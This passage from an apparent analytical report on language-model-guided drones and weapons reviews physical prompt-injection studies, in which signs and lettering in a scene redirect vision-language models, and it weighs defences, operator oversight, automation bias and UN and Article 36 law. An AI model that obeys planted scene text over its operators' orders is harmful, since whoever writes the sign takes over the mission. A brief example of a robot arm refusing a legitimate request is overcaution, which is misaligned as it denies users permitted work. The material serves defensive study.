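| Choose a safe roof for an emergency landing | Simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
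| Find a particular police car from the air | Simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choose a driving action | Street images with a sign added digitally | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Stop behind another vehicle, sign on that vehicle | Physical | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Stop behind another vehicle, sign beside the route | Physical | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's preferred driving action a third of the time without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Signs also don't always work. Burbano and colleagues show two plain ones that the driving system correctly ignored.

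The police-car task is the closest to order 1. A detector proposes candidate cars, and a vision-language model checks each one against the description. Lettering on a civilian car made GPT-4o accept it as the police car in 91 per cent of the new images. Telling the model to ignore lettering would have a drawback, because people use lettering to distinguish one force's patrol car from another's. Without the attack, GPT-4o had refused to confirm an unmarked police car because it lacked such lettering.

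Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a simulator, where the view and lighting kept changing. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it went to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs.

In the physical test, the researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the vehicle and the sign, and scored the model's command for each photograph. In one case GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as its reason for moving forward. An operator with time to read that explanation would probably have stopped the vehicle.

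An attacker who knew the exact camera view did better on that view but worse on others. Signs made for a single landing image worked 84 per cent of the time on that image and 48 per cent on new images. An enemy can rarely predict the exact view from a moving drone, so the lower figure is more relevant.

### When the attacker doesn't know the order

An enemy usually won't know what the commander told the system. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore assumed an attacker who knew only public facts, such as the model's name, and couldn't try anything on the deployed system. They tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings, where attacks succeeded 16 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. They then tested six models on a real ground vehicle that sent its images to a server. Printed text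 in the vehicle's view succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time.

An attack counted as successful if the output contained a word the attacker had chosen. This is a fair measure when a vehicle answers with a driving command, but when the model answers a question about the scene, a success may mean only that it mentioned the word.

Success fell sharply as the text became harder to read:

| Condition in the physical test | Success across the six models |
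|---|---|
| 1 m away | 81–99% |
| 5 m away | 5–36% |
| Camera facing the text | 67–99% |
| Camera at 60° to the text | 3–31% |

Ling and colleagues' results at 60 degrees don't fit their claim that the attack is highly robust to viewing angle. A drone's camera points down from much farther away than 5 m, so most writing at street level would be too small or too slanted for an ordinary camera. That would change with a zoom lens, or in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is close.

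Text in a scene can do harm by slowing a robot's model down, even if it doesn't redirect the robot. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes the model reason for too long. If a weapon is tracking a moving lorry, a correct answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

### Why some models ignore signs

Chang and colleagues found much lower success rates. In picture-editing and object-handling tasks, they gave seven models an order and put conflicting text in the image. The attacker could change only what was in the camera's view. In their comparison of undefended models, plain misleading text succeeded in 0 to 11.5 per cent of cases. More elaborate text raised the average success rate against GPT-4o from 7.8 to as much as 28.7 per cent, although the most elaborate version did worse than plain text.

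GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text in that comparison, but it followed only 3.7 per cent of the helpful text, such as a copyright notice on a picture. It could read the words well, so it apparently left them out of its plans. A weapon that behaved like this would resist hostile signs but might also disregard a notice that a building is a hospital. Chang and colleagues conclude that models respond more to both kinds of text as their perception improves, but GPT-5 doesn't fit that pattern.

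The results may differ from the earlier ones partly because of the orders. Burbano and colleagues asked open questions, such as which roof was safe, and the model had to find the answer in the scene. In the later study, the order already specified the action, so the text had to override it. If this explains the difference, order 1 gives some protection, because the commander has chosen a lorry. Order 3, to stop the resupply, leaves the model to choose a target from what it sees, so a sign can influence more of the decision. This is only an inference, since the two teams used different signs, tasks and scoring.

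Altered images succeeded in 94 per cent of cases when the attacker had full access to a small open model called Qwen, its standing instructions and at least an approximate version of the order. The same kind of alteration succeeded at most 14 per cent of the time on InternVL and about 1 per cent on GPT-4o. The attacker edited the images digitally, which Chang and colleagues consider less feasible against robots. But an enemy could get full access to a drone's model by recovering a crashed drone, or by downloading the model if its developer had published it.

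### Ordinary signs

Text and images in a scene can mislead a model even when nobody intends harm. In an edited street scene from Chang and colleagues, the user told a car to drive ahead, but an arrow on a roadside advertisement made it turn right. In a physical test, a robot arm refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained words it misread as a warning.

The opposite error also occurred when the arm ignored a handwritten note about wet paint and the driving model ignored a sign that the road was closed. These single examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

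Towns contain a lot of writing that could affect what a weapon detects. Under order 2, for instance, the word "tank" on the side of a tank-cleaning company's lorry might push the lorry over a detector's threshold for "tank". This is easy to test, using only photographs of ordinary commercial vehicles.

### Defences and what they cost

Chang and colleagues propose separating observation from decision by using three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether to follow them, and the third writes the plan. They compared this with a filter that removes every instruction it finds in the image. The ranges below cover seven styles of text shown to an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o.

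| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7–28.7% | 17.3–65.0% |
| Filter that removes all instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Separate observation, judgement and planning | 0.7–5.3% | 80.7–100% |

The separated design requires three model calls instead of one, which strains a drone's small computer. Its performance also depends on the model, and with DeepSeek it followed only 38 per cent of the helpful text. It was weak against altered images, reducing the attack success rate on Qwen only from 94 to 56 per cent. Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced that rate to 3.6 per cent, so a developer would probably want both defences.

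When the judging model decides that a sign is helpful, the planner sets aside the user's order and follows only the sign. That is reasonable for a copyright notice, but it would be dangerous in a weapon, because a wrong judgement would let whoever wrote the sign control the mission. A safer rule would let text in the scene stop or narrow an attack but never start or widen one. The enemy could exploit this rule by putting a false hospital sign on an ammunition store, but misuse of protective emblems is already unlawful, and a person could review the case.

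Masking the text before the image reaches the model is simpler. Ling and colleagues tested masking and written warnings to the model, each in a strict and a loose version. All four reduced the attack's success. Masking all text worked best but removed useful signs, while the loose versions kept more of those signs but let more attacks through. Losing the text might matter little for order 1, because colour and position identify the lorry, but it would make an order to find a lorry with a particular number plate impossible to carry out.

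Burbano and colleagues didn't test defences, but they doubt that authentication (accepting instructions only from verified senders) can work on public streets or in disaster zones. Their objection is weaker for an armed drone, which has a known chain of command and no reason to take new targets from strangers, although it must still recognise a surrender or a red cross. Authentication is also the natural defence against forged messages on the data link.

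Authentication won't catch every attack, because a genuine drone can copy misleading text from a sign into its report. Chang and colleagues found that text transcribed from an image could still influence the next model that read it. If Scout AI's vehicles report to the orchestrator in words, authentication would prove which vehicle sent a report but not that the words in it are harmless.

Comparing sensors could expose some misleading labels, since a van labelled as a tank still lacks a tank's engine heat and radar return. It would help less with order 1, where two blue lorries may look alike to every sensor. It wouldn't help against a visual command to abandon the mission, because there is no false object to check. The nearest test was a single landing example in which Chang and colleagues' system rejected a reassuring sign because it detected people on the roof. The system compared two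 parts of one image rather than data from two sensors, and the example gives no success rate.

Limits on the drone's actions work best outside the model. The instructions for Ling and colleagues' vehicle listed six permitted commands, and the attack still succeeded. Enforcing that list more strictly wouldn't have helped much, because a turn is a permitted command even when a sign has prompted it.

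Enforcing limits in separate code matters more for weapons release. Under the rule for the careful version of order 2, misleading text might make the detector classify a bus as armoured, but it can't supply the required approval from a person. It could still send the drone the wrong way or show that person a convincing but wrong target. None of these experiments measured how much such a limit reduces harm.

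### A seeker that can't read

A conventional seeker with a fixed list of target classes can also be deceived. A flare, for example, can draw off a heat-seeking missile. But Burbano and colleagues say that visual commands don't work on simpler vision networks, which can't interpret instructions.

| Interference | Fixed-class seeker | Vision-language model that only finds objects | Vision-language model that also plans |
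|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy with a target's shape or heat | Can attract it | Can attract it | Can attract it |
| Misleading label | Probably little effect | Can change which object matches | Can change which object matches |
| Visual command | Can't give it a new task | Can't give it a new task by itself | Can change the task |
| Forged order | Matters only if the link can change its target | Can change the phrase it searches for | Can change the whole mission |

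A seeker fooled by a decoy still strikes something that fits its target profile, and testers can work out much of what fits before anyone uses the weapon. A planning model that follows instructions written on a sign could do anything its functions allow. Fixed profiles are not always safer, since a mine triggered only by weight can't recognize a hospital sign. But a developer who uses the vision-language model only to find objects, and leaves the mission to ordinary code, can still describe targets in words while removing the easiest way for a sign to change the system's task.

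Interference is harder to notice when the order is looser. If a drone with order 1 turns away from the hangar, a supervisor can see that something is wrong. If text near the river makes a drone with order 3 switch from lorries to the ferry, the switch still fits the order to stop the resupply, so the supervisor has less reason to suspect interference.

### From test vehicles to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon, so they can't show whether anyone has affected a fielded one. The physical tests used small vehicles at short range, and the newest model in any of them was GPT-4o or one of its contemporaries. Chang and colleagues' GPT-5 results reflect technology from 2025. An armed force might also train a model on its own images. Burbano and colleagues expect that this alone wouldn't remove the weakness, but they left the question for later work.

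An actual attack would be hard to recognise, since a drone that hits the wrong lorry because of a label looks the same from the outside as one that made an ordinary detection error. To tell them apart, investigators would need the drone's camera images, the model's output and the order, and an expendable drone may destroy its own copies of all three when it strikes.

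## Studies of operators who command machines by conversation

Many of the safeguards discussed so far rely on a person, for example to answer the drone's question about two blue lorries, approve a vehicle that the detector has classed as armoured, or notice that a sign has sent a drone the wrong way. Experiments with operators can show how well people do these tasks. The recent drone experiments cover searches and inspections, and none put participants in charge of a weapon, so they are better evidence about workload than about decisions to use force.

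### What control requires

Supporters of meaningful human control generally want the user to know the system and the place where it will operate, to make a real decision about each use of force, and to be able to intervene afterwards. They also want somebody to bear responsibility for the result. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of such control. A commander can presumably have this understanding without knowing how the software works, as long as she knows what the system will do with her order.

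Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: an investigator can trace the system's conduct to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

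Neither condition requires a person to press a button before each strike, and pressing one isn't enough to satisfy either. Suppose a drone with order 3, to stop the resupply across the bridge, has targeted the ferry, and refugees board it at ten o'clock. The commander would now want to spare the ferry. If the drone attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if the commander never realised that the software might choose a ferry, and the engineers who did realise this didn't know where the drone would be used. Both conditions would still fail if an operator had pressed "confirm" without knowing any of this.

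Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that the debate on autonomous weapons focuses too much on the weapon and too little on the decisions that lead to its use. NATO's targeting process has six phases. Political leaders first issue guidance, which is often "very broad and vague". Commanders turn it into separate tasks, staff officers develop and rank targets, and others match each target with a weapon or non-lethal means. Ekelhof, who spoke with more than fifty practitioners, suggests that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

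A loose order near the top of this process is therefore normal. People narrow it in stages, and the process is meant to let them trace every target back to an objective. An orchestrator given order 3 could do most of that narrowing in seconds, without anyone seeing the intermediate results. Ekelhof thinks autonomous technology could increase or reduce human control over targeting. With an orchestrator, the effect on control probably depends on whether someone reads the target list before the drones leave.

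### What the UN text asks for

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. States should place the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should be able to deactivate the weapons in time, or build in a way for them to shut down or destroy themselves. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. None of the sample orders states all four limits:

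| Limit | Order 1: the blue lorry | Order 2: any armoured vehicle | Order 3: stop the resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | One lorry | Armoured vehicles | None |
| Duration | None | Until noon | Tonight |
| Area | Beside the north hangar | The marked area | The bridge, loosely |
| Number of engagements | One, by implication | None | None |

Even order 1 has a gap, because it sets no deadline. A drone that found no blue lorry could wait by the hangar until one arrived. Software could catch such gaps by refusing any order with a limit missing, and a form with four boxes would do this as well as a language model.

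States disagreed about how continuous the control must be. In 2025 the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, such as before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. At the group's last session, in 2026, states debated the Chair's suggestion to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that human control continues while the system operates. The United Kingdom argued that the judgment must be human but that human mechanisms are only one part of control.

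The new word order would make it easier to argue that a commander can approve a plan for order 3, rely on a geofence for much of the control, and sleep while it runs. Bangladesh warned against something similar when it said human involvement mustn't become "merely remote or procedural". Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout an operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat. That argument is good for air defence but weak for order 3, because order 3 lasts all night. The United Nations transcript records Türkiye saying on the last day that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

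The ICRC, by contrast, holds that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander who gives order 3 can't control those effects while the type of target remains open. The ICRC also wanted to restore two limits from earlier drafts, one on the number of engagements and one that restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The second would rule out attacks on the bridge and the ferry, though probably not on an army's own supply lorries.

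The requirement that people understand the weapon also weakened. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to keep provisions that would make these systems predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, one delegation proposed as a practical standard that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. But the adopted report contains none of the four terms, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes.

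In den Bosch had changed a related paragraph because, he told delegates, an understanding "is difficult to ensure". He explained in the United Nations transcript of 3 September that the revised wording instead ensures that people *can* understand. A state might meet that standard with a good manual and a training course, but only tests with people can show whether an operator at three in the morning understands what a drone is about to do.

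### Purposes, limits and fluent replies

Supporters of natural-language tasking can argue that it improves control by letting commanders state purposes and limits directly, which is also part of the American case for it. With menus, the commander behind order 3 might mark the bridge, select "attack" and pick a type of vehicle, but the software would never receive her purpose. In plain language, she can add "turn the lorries back if you can, and leave the ferry alone". The tracking condition requires a system to respond to reasons like these, so plain language gives the system at least a chance of meeting it.

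The benefit disappears if the limit is lost before it reaches the drones. Vision-language models handle negation badly, so an instruction such as "leave the ferry alone" needs to be turned into a rule in ordinary code before it offers much protection.

Critics can answer that conversation weakens control because a fluent reply hides how the machine has interpreted an order. Suppose the orchestrator answers order 3 with "Understood. I will prevent enemy resupply across the bridge until dawn." The commander may take this rewording of the order as a sign of understanding, although the software may already have put the ferry on its list. The reply does not show that the order left out the type of target, which a menu would show as an empty box.

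A better reply would be "I plan to attack cargo lorries on the northern road, and the ferry if they switch to it. I have assumed that the ferry carries no passengers." The commander can object to any part of that. A developer can require such replies, but a language model that writes them freely may describe a plan slightly different from the one it sends to the vehicles. Ordinary software should therefore generate the list of targets and limits from the commands sent to the vehicles, though the model can still write the rest of the reply.

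For order 3, plain language is probably useful for giving the order but most harmful in the machine's reply, so a cautious design might accept orders in words and return plans as a map and a table.

### What the drone experiments measured

The most favourable recent result comes from a search-and-rescue system in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025). Its screen shows live video and thermal images beside a dialogue that contains the generated plans, with a dashboard of drones and settings on the other side. Compared with manual coding, the system cut average mission time by 64.2 per cent and reduced workload, and 94 per cent of missions succeeded. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of conversation, because a commander would normally use a ground station with maps and menus rather than write code.

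In the same study, operators reviewed the first version of each plan and could correct it in a few words, such as "Avoid the northwest quadrant" after a weather alert. The system replanned successfully in 97 per cent of the cases they flagged. This supports the claim that plain language makes plans easy to correct. But the figure covers only problems that operators noticed, so it excludes any flawed plan that a tired operator misread and approved.

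*Chat with UAV* surveyed 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots. They watched anonymised clips of five tasks, drawn at random from a set of 20 that included inspecting a target and patrolling an area. One group compared the conversational system with a traditional ground station. The other, of 40 people, compared it with simpler language-model systems and preferred the version that divides the work between two agents. The participants did not operate the system, so they could judge whether a flight looked competent but did not have to work out during a mission whether the drone was doing what they meant, as an operator would. The system also responded more slowly than direct manual control because it depended on a remote language model.

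*FleetScape* (2026) gives better evidence on fleet size. Pilots inspected sites with 5, 10 and 15 drones, working mainly from a mixed-reality "sandtable", a three-dimensional map displayed in front of them. The study therefore tests supervision of a fleet and provides little evidence about conversation. The researchers paused the session at set points to ask the pilots what was happening. The pilots also rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10, with 7 or more meaning that the workload is no longer tolerable.

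| Drones | Average workload | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.17 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 5.83 | 2.14 |
| 15 | 6.33 | 2.16 |

The average stayed just below 7, but the standard deviation was above 2, so some pilots must have gone well above 7. Workload rose most between 5 and 10 drones. Inspection per drone fell only slightly over that step and fell more between 10 and 15. Pilots may have coped at first by working harder, then reached a point where they could not work any harder.

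Pilots also felt less aware of the situation as the fleet grew, but tests of their mission awareness gave mixed results. If how aware pilots feel can differ from what they know, asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor way to test whether they are in control.

Several systems for talking to drones have not been tested with human participants. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) notes that an earlier language-model system for communicating with a drone team involved no human studies. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions with three foundation models but no human participants, and presents its implications for operators as hypotheses.

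None of these experiments measured whether people notice when a machine has misunderstood their order, which is what matters most for the sample orders. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give officers order 3, show them a plan that includes the ferry without pointing it out, and count how many approve it. About 40 officers per interface would usually be enough to distinguish a design with which half of them notice the ferry from one with which four in five do. The nearest existing evidence comes from Siu and colleagues' game of capture the flag, in which people tended to approve faulty rules.

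### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, can kill people even when no language model is involved. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Someone in the Patriot crew was in a position to stop the launch and had the authority to do so, which is all that some proposals for human control require.

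Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and no aircraft was at risk, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for soldiers. They do suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators rely on it too much, at least for a while. A half-day course may therefore not be enough to meet the December UN draft's request that states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

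In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers came with explanations, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained contradictions. Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate.

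Neither experiment involved soldiers or weapons, and a participant who gets a quiz question wrong loses very little. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they usually come with less time and a commander waiting for an answer. The results also count against the common proposal that a drone should explain why it chose a target. For order 3, "I selected the ferry because it is carrying ammunition" may persuade an operator more than an unexplained box on a screen, even if the model has no evidence of ammunition. A link to the picture of someone loading the crates would be more useful because the operator could check it.

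The earlier example of order 2 shows how much can depend on the operator. The detector flagged 68 objects, of which 18 were armoured vehicles and 50 were not. Suppose that the operator approves all 18 real targets:

| Share of false targets the operator rejects | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that hit a real target |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 | 78 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 42 per cent |
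| 10 per cent | 45 | 29 per cent |

Every row has the same detector and the same order. A formal specification can guarantee that a person approved each of these strikes, but the first and last operators would both satisfy it.

Improving the detector would reduce the number of wrong requests, but it could also make each one harder to catch. An operator who has approved 49 correct requests in a row will probably look less closely at the fiftieth. Testers can counter this by inserting known false targets and recording how many the operator rejects, provided the software cannot release a weapon when the operator approves a planted target.

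### Three ways to ask for approval

Designers can ask a person to approve the whole plan, to approve each engagement, or to veto an engagement within a time limit. The choice matters most for order 3:

| Design | What the person judges | What she can catch with order 3 | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Types of target and limits, before launch | The ferry on the list of targets | The drones stay on the ground |
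| Each engagement | One object in one picture | People on the deck of the ferry | The drone holds fire |
| Veto | The same picture, with a countdown | The same, if she looks in time | The drone strikes |

A commander who approves the whole plan in advance cannot know whether an ambulance will later join the convoy, but this is the only point at which the commander can calmly ask why the plan includes the ferry. The search-and-rescue study used whole-plan approval, but its operators only had to improve a plan, not authorise harm to anyone.

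Having an operator approve each engagement suits orders 1 and 2, because with a clear picture she can see that the lorry is grey. With order 3, she still can't tell from the picture why the software chose the ferry.

Unlike a requirement for approval, a veto lets the strike go ahead if the operator does nothing. The operator may be answering another drone, have lost the video or have fainted. Most definitions of autonomous weapons would still cover a weapon with a veto, since it can select and engage a target without anyone intervening. The design makes sense for air defence, where doing nothing may also get people killed. A lorry crossing a bridge is rarely that kind of emergency, and a drone that holds fire can usually follow it.

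### Fifteen seconds

Each of these designs needs the operator's time. Suppose that one operator supervises 20 vehicles, and each raises one request every five minutes. The average time available for each request is

$$t=\frac{300\ \text{seconds}}{20}=15\ \text{seconds}$$

In those 15 seconds the operator has to read the request, find the object in the picture, check around it for civilians, compare it with the order and decide. The calculation includes no time for talking to the commander, looking at the map, drinking water or asking which of two lorries the commander meant.

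*UAV-SwarmAgent* summarises a long-standing result about such limits: the number of robots one person can handle depends on how long each can manage alone compared with how long it takes to attend to it. In its simplest form,

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{alone}}+T_{\text{service}}}{T_{\text{service}}}$$

One operator can handle 20 drones if each needs 15 seconds of attention every five minutes, but only five if a proper check takes a minute. Five was also the smallest fleet in *FleetScape*, and pilots already rated their workload above 4 at that size, even though they had no strikes to approve.

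Operators will have less time for each request when several arrive close together. If requests arrive at random, about 8 per cent of 15-second periods will contain three or more, which leaves 5 seconds or less for each. But requests from a swarm are unlikely to be random, because drones that watch the same road will find the same convoy. If all 20 ask at once and the operator takes 15 seconds over each, the last waits 4 minutes and 45 seconds. A lorry travelling at 40 km/h will have gone about 3 km by then, so the picture in the request will be badly out of date.

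When a drone will strike unless the operator vetoes it, delay leads directly to strikes that nobody has reviewed, even though the manufacturer can truthfully say that a human had the power to stop every one. Suppose that requests arrive at random, that checks take 12 seconds on average but vary widely, and that the drone strikes 30 seconds after each request unless the operator opens it, which stops the countdown. By a standard queueing calculation, about 16 per cent of requests would expire unopened and end in a strike, although the operator would be busy only about two-thirds of the time. Requests expire when several arrive close together or when one check takes unusually long.

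An orchestrator could save time by grouping requests, for example by presenting a convoy of six lorries as a single decision. But if the fourth vehicle were an ambulance, the operator's approval would cover it too. The orchestrator could also rank requests by urgency, which would give the software some influence over which ones the operator sees before she tires.

For order 3, the safest arrangement probably combines two of the designs. The commander approves a plan that specifies the target types, area, deadline and maximum number of strikes. An operator then approves each engagement, and the drone holds fire if she doesn't answer. The orchestrator should also limit requests to the rate at which she can check them properly. At a limit of one a minute, three-quarters of the requests in the example would go unanswered and some enemy lorries would cross the bridge. An armed force that finds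 this unacceptable can assign four operators to the 20 vehicles, but it then loses much of the saving in personnel that made the swarm attractive.

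## Legal analysis: reviewing a weapon whose tasks are set at the time of use

Before an armed force fields a weapon, somebody must decide whether the law allows it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review is manageable when engineers have fixed what the weapon attacks, but if an operator can type in any target, the reviewer has to judge uses that nobody has thought of yet.

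### What a reviewer has to decide

The duty binds states that have joined the protocol, as most have. The United States never ratified it but reviews new weapons under its own rules. At the UN experts' last session, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none, according to the UN transcript.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or oblige a state to publish its findings, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was. A clause in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom considered this encouragement the most valuable part of the clause.

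The ICRC says the reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use". The reviewer doesn't have to foresee every misuse. A rifle passes because soldiers can normally use it lawfully, even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner.

The legal review of an autonomous weapon depends largely on whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. According to the ICRC, this depends on the target profile, the sensors that detect it, the software that triggers the strike and the accuracy of the strike itself. A reviewer can examine all four in a heat-seeking missile, but a drone that takes typed orders has no target profile until the operator enters one. The operator might type "armoured vehicle", "lorry with an aerial" or "anyone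 near the bridge". The reviewer can't easily dismiss the last order as misuse if the manufacturer sells the drone on its ability to take any order.

The reviewer could reject such a weapon, or approve it on conditions that make its uses predictable. These conditions could include a fixed vocabulary, limits on where and when the weapon operates, new reviews after updates, and checks when the commander gives an order.

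### A fixed vocabulary

A reviewer could approve, say, 40 phrases and require the software to reject everything else. Testers could then try each approved phrase on real targets and on the civilian objects that most resemble them.

With 300 trials per phrase, 40 phrases need 12,000 trials. Repeating them by day and by night in three landscapes brings the total to 72,000. Recorded images make this many trials practical, but they can't show what the drone would do next, such as flying closer for a better look.

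A long list also makes it more likely that some bad phrases will pass by luck. A phrase that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If all 40 phrases failed at that rate, about two would still complete their trials without one.

The list grows quickly once operators can combine words. Order 1 combines a colour, a type of vehicle and a location. Ten colours, 40 types and 20 kinds of location give 8,000 possible orders, and testing each one 300 times would take 2.4 million trials. Testers would instead have to assume that combinations behave as their parts do, which is risky because SAM 3 gives the noun more weight than the colour.

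A fixed list would exclude order 3, to stop the resupply, unless the armed force added a phrase such as "enemy supplies". The software would then have to decide what counts as supplies.

### Limits on targets, area and time

A reviewer can also focus less on how tasks are worded and instead restrict where the weapon is used. Besides its four limits on scale, the December UN draft provides that states should keep these weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". The ICRC would go further and allow them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It says armed forces already use most autonomous weapons this way, or put up barriers to keep civilians out.

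With such limits, the reviewer can assume that the software will match the wrong object and ask what else is in the area. In a stretch of sea that a navy has closed to shipping, even a badly worded order can do little harm to civilians, so the reviewer needs less evidence about the model and more about the area. Useful evidence would include traffic surveys, flights with jammed GPS to test the boundary, and proof that the drone stops at the deadline.

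This works less well near a town, where the result again depends on the model. A reviewer in a ministry also can't know what traffic will use a bridge two years later, so the condition becomes an instruction that a commander has to apply. An area without civilians may still contain people the law protects, such as the crew of an armoured vehicle who have climbed out to surrender.

### Reviewing again after an update

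The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including changes that come from machine learning. The December UN draft says that states "should" review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

By the last session, this clause was in draft paragraph 39. Some delegations wanted to remove it, but Ukraine argued that it covers changes to existing weapons, while the clause before it covers new ones. The United Kingdom asked for the wording "material impact", a standard more familiar to the lawyers who carry out reviews.

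The paragraph's opening words also changed from "should" to "must, in accordance with their legal obligations", according to a delegate from Utrecht University. That wording is less strict than it looks for a state outside the protocol, because it refers to obligations the state already has. The United Nations transcript records Türkiye's statement that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations.

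However states word the standard, an armed force can't tell whether a new version of a model has a material impact until somebody tests it. A sensible first test is to run the same recordings through the old and new versions and have people examine every case where the answers differ. If 3,000 independent recordings produce no differences, the true rate of changed answers is probably below 0.1 per cent for similar material. The test should also cover changes to the detection threshold, the developer's standing instructions and any compression used to fit the model on the drone.

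The armed force needs access to both versions to do this, and a supplier may not want to provide it. UNODA lists a March 2026 side event by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which described procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews. During procurement, a buyer can also insist on receiving each version and forbid updates it hasn't approved.

Reviewing a weapon again after each software update doesn't cover new phrases. An operator who changes "armoured vehicle" to "lorry with an aerial" changes the target profile at least as much as many updates do, without modifying the software. An armed force could argue that accepting new phrases is part of the function it already reviewed. But then the original review must have included evidence about phrases nobody had tried, or the new phrase needs its own review.

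### Checks when the commander gives the order

Part of the checking could wait until the commander has written the order. Before launch, the software could test her phrase on a library of pictures and show her the matches. At SAM 3's speed of 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor, 2,000 pictures would take a minute. If "armoured vehicle" matched six cash vans, she could reword the order or ask a legal adviser.

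The check works only if the library resembles the area and the commander notices the cash vans. An armed force can test both conditions. The check still fails for anything missing from the library, such as a locally built tractor. It also can't replace the earlier review, because Article 36 requires the state to reach its conclusion when it acquires or adopts the weapon.

The Utrecht delegate, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Such logs would help with later reviews by showing what operators actually type. If a third of the orders resembled order 3, a reviewer could no longer treat loose orders as unusual.

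### Verifying a particular target

When the commander gives an order, a separate duty also applies. Under Article 57 of the same protocol, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that its target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts:

- Gather information about the possible target.
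- Assess how reliable the information is.
- Characterize the target in law, for example as a military objective.
- Confirm that this particular object is the one to which the other steps relate, which Sari calls individuation.

Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular person or object, not its category. A commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets may still not know whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He cites the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none, and a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls wasn't enough.

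The table shows who performs each part if nobody approves a picture before the strike.

| Part of the duty | Order 1: the blue lorry | Order 2: any armoured vehicle | Order 3: stop the resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Commander at first, then the machine | Mostly the machine | Mostly the machine |
| Assess its reliability | Both | Machine, using a threshold that people set | Machine |
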